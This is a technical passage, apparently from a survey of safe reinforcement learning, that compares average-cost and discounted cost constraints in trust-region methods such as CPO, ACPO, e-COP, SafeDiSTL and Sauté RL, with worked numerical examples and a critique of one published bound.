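Here $J_C$ is the average cost per step. The action value $\bar Q_C(s,a)$ fixes both the starting state and the first action, and the average-cost advantage is $\bar A_C = \bar Q_C - \bar V_C$.

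Suppose a robot on open ground enters a hazardous area with probability 0.001 at each step, leaves it with probability 0.039, and incurs a cost of 1 per step inside. It spends 2.5% of its time there, so its average cost is 0.025. Starting inside the area rather than outside adds 25 units of future cost, which is the difference between the two differential values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted values differ by only 20. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, the average cost stays the same, but the differential values differ by 250 and the discounted values by only 72.

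For γ near 1, the discounted value is roughly $J_C/(1-\gamma) + \bar V_C(s)$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the first term is 250 in this example. This term is the same in every state and cancels in the advantage, but the critic still has to learn it, whereas an average-cost critic learns only the differences between states.

In the CPO problem, the cost condition becomes

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[\bar A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d.$$

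Every term is now a cost per step, so there is no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to get wrong.

Average cost can also express an episodic limit. If every episode lasts $T$ steps and then restarts, the average cost over many episodes is the episodic cost divided by $T$, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes exactly 0.025 per step. Because an action cannot affect costs after the restart, the average-cost advantage equals the undiscounted episodic advantage if the state includes the time step. Zhang and Ross's theorems do not cover this case directly, because they exclude processes that repeat on a fixed cycle.

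When episode lengths vary, the average cost per step is the expected cost per episode divided by the expected length. A policy could therefore meet a limit on average cost by adding safe steps, without reducing its cost per episode. For example, if the limit is 0.025 per step, a cost of 25 over 500 steps is twice the limit, but the same cost over 1,000 steps meets it.

### Mixing in place of discounting

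Without discounting, the bound needs some other limit on how much the distribution of visited states can change. Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant, κ, which is the expected number of steps to reach a target state drawn at random from the policy's long-run distribution over states. κ is the same for every starting state, and it is small if the process has a short mixing time.

Their bound on the surrogate's error is

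$$\Bigl|J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[\bar A_C(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr| \le 2(\kappa-1)\,\bar\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\bigr],$$

where κ is the largest value for any policy, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest average size of the advantage in any state under the new policy. In a trust region, the new policy's average cost is then at most $d + (\kappa-1)\,\bar\epsilon\sqrt{2\delta}$. This result contradicts Tessler and colleagues, who had stated that CPO could not handle constraints on average cost.

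In the hazard example, $\kappa-1$ is 25 for the faster process and 250 for the slower one. With $\delta = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $\bar\epsilon$ are about 3.5 and 35. The corresponding factor in CPO's bound, converted to cost per step at $\gamma = 0.995$, is 28. The new bound can be looser than CPO's, but it applies to undiscounted cost and stays finite.

The result still gives no practical guarantee for a robot. Even if every step led to a fresh random state, κ would equal the number of states, which is infinite when sensor readings are continuous. The result is more useful as advice on step size, since a slowly mixing process needs a smaller trust region.

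### Estimating the advantages

The one-step prediction error becomes

$$\delta_t = c_t - \hat J_C + \bar V_C(s_{t+1}) - \bar V_C(s_t),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the mean cost per step in the batch and $\bar V_C$ is now the critic's prediction. GAE adds these errors up with weights $\lambda^l$ and no discount. Setting γ to 1 in an ordinary critic would not work in an endless task. At a constant cost of 0.025, each refit on bootstrapped targets would raise every prediction by another 0.025, without end.

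Without discounting, only $\lambda$ limits the noise from later steps. In the toy problem, $\lambda = 0.95$ removed most of this noise, but it makes the estimate depend much more on the critic. A cost 200 steps after an action has a weight of about 0.00004 in the observed part of the estimate. The rest of the credit has to come from the critic predicting higher future costs from the more dangerous state that the action led to.

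An error in $\hat J_C$ affects the constraint directly but is less serious for the gradient, because in a long run it shifts nearly all advantages by the same amount, as an error in the baseline would.

### Zhang and Ross's experiments

Zhang and Ross first tested the idea without constraints, comparing TRPO at several discount factors with ATRPO, its average-reward version, on three simulated robots. They ran each setting ten times for ten million steps. To make the tasks continuous, they gave a robot that fell during training a penalty of 100 and had it continue from a random starting state.

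On HalfCheetah, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On Humanoid, ATRPO obtained 50.1% more reward than the best version of TRPO over test episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and 913% more over episodes of up to 10,000. The discounted Humanoid policies started faster but fell over after a median of 452.5 steps, while all ten average-reward policies were still upright after 10,000. TRPO's best discount factor was 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.95 on Humanoid, so raising γ did not reliably bring TRPO closer to the undiscounted goal.

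Their constrained experiment is much less informative about discounting because it compares an average-cost version of CPO only with unconstrained ATRPO, not with discounted CPO. The constrained policies kept the robots' average speed within the limit of 2.0 and still earned high rewards. However, the cost of speed is immediate, so a discounted critic might have done just as well.

### ACPO

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, turned average-cost CPO into a fuller algorithm and tested it against other constrained methods. Each update has five steps:

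1. Run the current policy and compute the average reward and average cost per step.
2. Train separate critics for reward and cost, and estimate advantages with undiscounted GAE. Both use $\lambda = 0.95$.
3. Solve the CPO problem with the average-cost condition.
4. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, take a recovery step instead.
5. Shorten the step with a line search until the estimated constraints hold.

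The recovery step differs from CPO's:

$$x = -\sqrt{2\delta}\left[t\,\frac{H^{-1}b}{\sqrt{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}} + (1-t)\,\frac{H^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\right].$$

With $t = 1$, the step is the same as CPO's. With a smaller $t$, the policy also moves against the reward gradient, on the theory that earning less reward in these tasks means incurring less cost. To first order, though, the step with $t = 1$ already lowers cost as much as any step in the trust region can. Agnihotri and colleagues used $t = 0.75$, but they list both 0.75 and 1 among the best settings, so the evidence for using a smaller $t$ is weak.

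The ACPO experiments compared it with CPO, CPO's close variant PCPO, and several other methods, over five runs per task. The tasks were Gather and Circle, from the original CPO experiments, and two traffic problems, Grid and Bottleneck. CPO, PCPO and PPO used $\gamma = 0.999$.

| Task | ACPO's average reward compared with CPO | ACPO's average reward compared with PCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 52.5% higher | 36.1% higher |
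| Ant-Gather | 41.1% higher | 61.5% higher |

ACPO stayed close to the cost limit in the Gather tasks but exceeded it more in the traffic tasks. Versions of PPO and ATRPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned the least reward on four tasks and still broke the constraints.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the discount on cost, because ACPO also removes the discount on reward and changes the recovery step. In the original experiments, Point-Gather episodes lasted only 15 steps. If ACPO's training kept that length, $\gamma = 0.999$ would discount the last step by just 1.4%, and the 52.5% gain would need another explanation.

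### When mixing is slow

Agnihotri and colleagues also replace Zhang and Ross's $\kappa-1$ with a smaller constant, $(1-\xi)^{-1/2}$, where $\xi$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1, maximised over policies. The resulting bound, which they present as tighter, is false when mixing is slow.

A robot moving between two rooms provides a counterexample to ACPO's lemma. One action switches rooms with probability 0.005 and the other with probability 0.995. If the robot always takes the first action, it spends half its time in each room. If it takes the second action once in a thousand times in the first room, and never in the second, its share of time in the second room rises from 50% to 54.5%. ACPO's lemma limits this increase to 0.5 percentage points, while Zhang and Ross's limits it to 5. If each step in the second room has a cost of 1, this small change in policy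 adds 45 units of cost per 1,000 steps.

Slow mixing also makes the average cost hard to measure, because successive costs are correlated. In the hazard example, the average cost over a batch of 5,000 steps, the size Zhang and Ross use, has a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.002 if the steps were independent. For the version that changes ten times more slowly, the standard error is 0.049, which is nearly twice the limit of 0.025 and about what ten independent steps would give.

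In the extreme case, a fallen robot stays on the ground forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Every policy with a constant chance of falling then has an average cost of 1, whether the robot takes an hour or a year to fall on average. Restarting the robot after a fall solves this, but the designer then has to choose a cost for each fall, which is much like choosing a penalty. In the reward experiments on Humanoid, raising the fall penalty from 100 to 200 or 500 lowered performance, though it stayed above TRPO's.

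### Convergence rates for average cost

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, prove convergence rates for policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. After $N$ environment steps, the shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation are both of order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with the previous rate of $N^{-1/5}$ for such policies. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.0025 per step, a tenth of the usual limit, takes 160,000 steps at the new rate and ten trillion at the old one. The rate for reward matches the lower bound for problems without constraints.

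The algorithm estimates the critics and the natural gradient in inner loops between updates to the policy and the multiplier. These loops use runs of random length: two steps half the time, four steps a quarter of the time, and so on up to a maximum. The rare long runs get more weight, so the estimate has the same mean as if every run had the maximum length. With a maximum of 1,024 steps, the average run is only about ten steps long. The drawback is that estimates occasionally have large weights.

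The result assumes that the process mixes under every policy and that some policy keeps cost below the limit by some margin. The learner must also know the mixing time $m$. Otherwise, the rate is $N^{-(1/2-\eta)}$ for a chosen $\eta > 0$, and it holds only once $N$ reaches roughly $m^{2/\eta}$. For $m = 100$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that is $10^{40}$ steps.

In small problems with a finite table of states, UC-CURL and PS-CURL estimate the transition probabilities and achieve a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ with no average constraint violation. Neither algorithm needs the mixing time as an input.

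### Finite episodes

An episode with a fixed end needs no assumption about mixing. Its undiscounted cost is finite, and the value function satisfies

$$V_C(s,t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_t + V_C(s_{t+1},t+1)\,\big|\,s_t = s\bigr], \qquad V_C(\cdot,T) = 0.$$

Adding up the advantages along an episode makes all the intermediate values cancel, which gives an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

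$$J_{\text{ep}}(\pi') - J_{\text{ep}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A_C(s_t,a_t,t)\right].$$

The expectation is over states visited by the new policy, so a trust-region method still has to approximate it with states from the old one. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis, uses a policy difference lemma for episodes to derive e-COP, an algorithm for constrained problems with a finite horizon. Agnihotri describes e-COP as the first policy optimisation method designed specifically for such problems. One experiment limits two costs at once, to 10 and 25.

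An existing algorithm can also use undiscounted episodic costs with small changes to its critic. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) does this for teams of robots that share a constraint, such as three robots pushing a package past obstacles it must not touch. It sets the cost discount to 1, keeps a separate λ in GAE, and sets the critic's prediction to zero at the end of the episode.

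Discounting would be wrong because of how they define cost. A step has a cost only if it increases the worst violation so far in the episode, and the cost is the size of the increase. The undiscounted sum is therefore the worst violation of the episode. For example, if the violation first reaches 1 at step 10 and then 2 at step 400, the costs add up to 2, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ they would add up to 0.92. The critics also receive the worst violation so far as an input, because future costs depend on it.

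With a single obstacle, the package reached its goal without a violation in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for a Lagrangian baseline. But the method also estimates how much each robot influenced the violation and divides the cost accordingly. When Zheng and colleagues divided the same undiscounted cost equally, the success rate fell to between 0.2% and 5.6%, depending on how they updated the multiplier. The improvement therefore came mostly from dividing the cost according to each robot's estimated influence.

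Removing the discount makes the critic's training noisier. At the first step of the toy problem, the sampled future cost has a standard deviation of 4.9, compared with 1.1 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Targets based on GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ and an accurate critic reduce the 4.9 to 0.5. However, the critic's errors are no longer discounted as they accumulate. With one-step bootstrapping, predictions 0.01 below their targets add up to an error of 10 over 1,000 steps, compared with 1 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Using $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the undiscounted error to about 0.5.

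The method also assumes that no costs occur after the last step. If the time limit exists only to keep training runs short, the agent learns to ignore a collision that would happen just afterwards, because the final prediction is set to zero. In some of their tasks, Zheng and colleagues instead discount the robots' individual costs by a factor of 0.99 and bootstrap at the time limit.

### Why the critic needs the time remaining

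Suppose a robot can get stuck in a hazard until the end of a 1,000-step episode, at a cost of 1 per step. A critic whose only input is the robot's position must predict the same cost whether 990 steps remain or 10. If the robot is equally likely to get stuck at any step, a critic trained on sampled costs will predict about 333, the average over all the stuck states in its training data. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimated cost of getting stuck is then about a third of the true cost when 990 steps remain and more than thirty times the true cost when 10 remain.

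Heavy discounting hides this problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost of being stuck is close to 100 until the last few hundred steps, so the time remaining has little effect on that cost for most of the episode.

Giving the critic the time step or the time remaining as an input removes the ambiguity. SafeDiSTL lists the time among the robots' inputs for a navigation task but not for the package task. The policy may also need the time, because the best policy under an episodic limit can depend on how much time is left. For example, a shortcut where the agent risks getting stuck incurs much less cost near the end of an episode.

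### Giving the policy its remaining budget

Another approach adds the remaining cost budget to the state. The budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and follows $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$. Sauté RL, a method from 2022, does this and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget falls below zero. Late costs reduce the budget as much as early ones, and the limit applies to every episode rather than to the average over episodes.

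In the toy problem, a policy with an expected cost of 25 exceeds 25 in about 45% of episodes. A policy that receives its remaining budget as an input can take the same risks until it has used 25 units and then choose only safe actions. This policy never exceeds the limit, and its average cost is only slightly lower, at about 23.

This works because the toy robot can always stop taking risks. A robot moving fast among hazards may have no safe action left when its budget runs out. It has to slow down before that happens, and it can learn to do so only from the penalty. The penalty may come hundreds of steps after the costs that used up the budget, so a discounted critic again gives it little weight early in the episode. Raising the discount factor restores that weight but also brings back the noise, which is worse here because the penalty is large and rare.

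The policy also has to learn how to act in each situation for every possible budget. If most training episodes end with plenty of budget left, it gets little training with a small one. The size of the penalty is another setting to choose. This approach was among those that failed to make the worst episodes safe in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation experiments.

### Raising γ for cost alone

A much simpler change is to keep $\gamma = 0.99$ for reward and raise it only for cost, which is easy with separate critics. At 0.999, a cost 200 steps after an action keeps most of its weight, but if costs at different steps are independent, the variance rises to more than half its undiscounted value.

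This is enough to correct the earlier example with 50 choices, in which avoiding the delayed costs meant giving up half as much reward as avoiding the immediate ones. The robot should avoid the delayed costs first, and it does if they keep more than half their weight. That requires a γ above about 0.9965, so 0.997 works but 0.995 does not. The multiplier then corrects the remaining difference in scale, and the robot gives up no more reward than necessary.

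Raising γ helps only if harm arrives within a time the designer can roughly predict. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a cost 2,000 steps later would again be weighted by only 0.14. Using different discount factors for reward and cost also distorts choices where both come late. If an action brings one unit of each after 200 steps, the reward counts as 0.13 and the cost as 0.82, so the agent is too cautious about such actions relative to others.

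None of the experiments above isolates the effect of the cost discount. Zhang and Ross varied the discount on reward in tasks without a cost constraint, Agnihotri and colleagues changed the reward and cost criteria together, and Zheng and colleagues kept the discount on the shared cost at 1.
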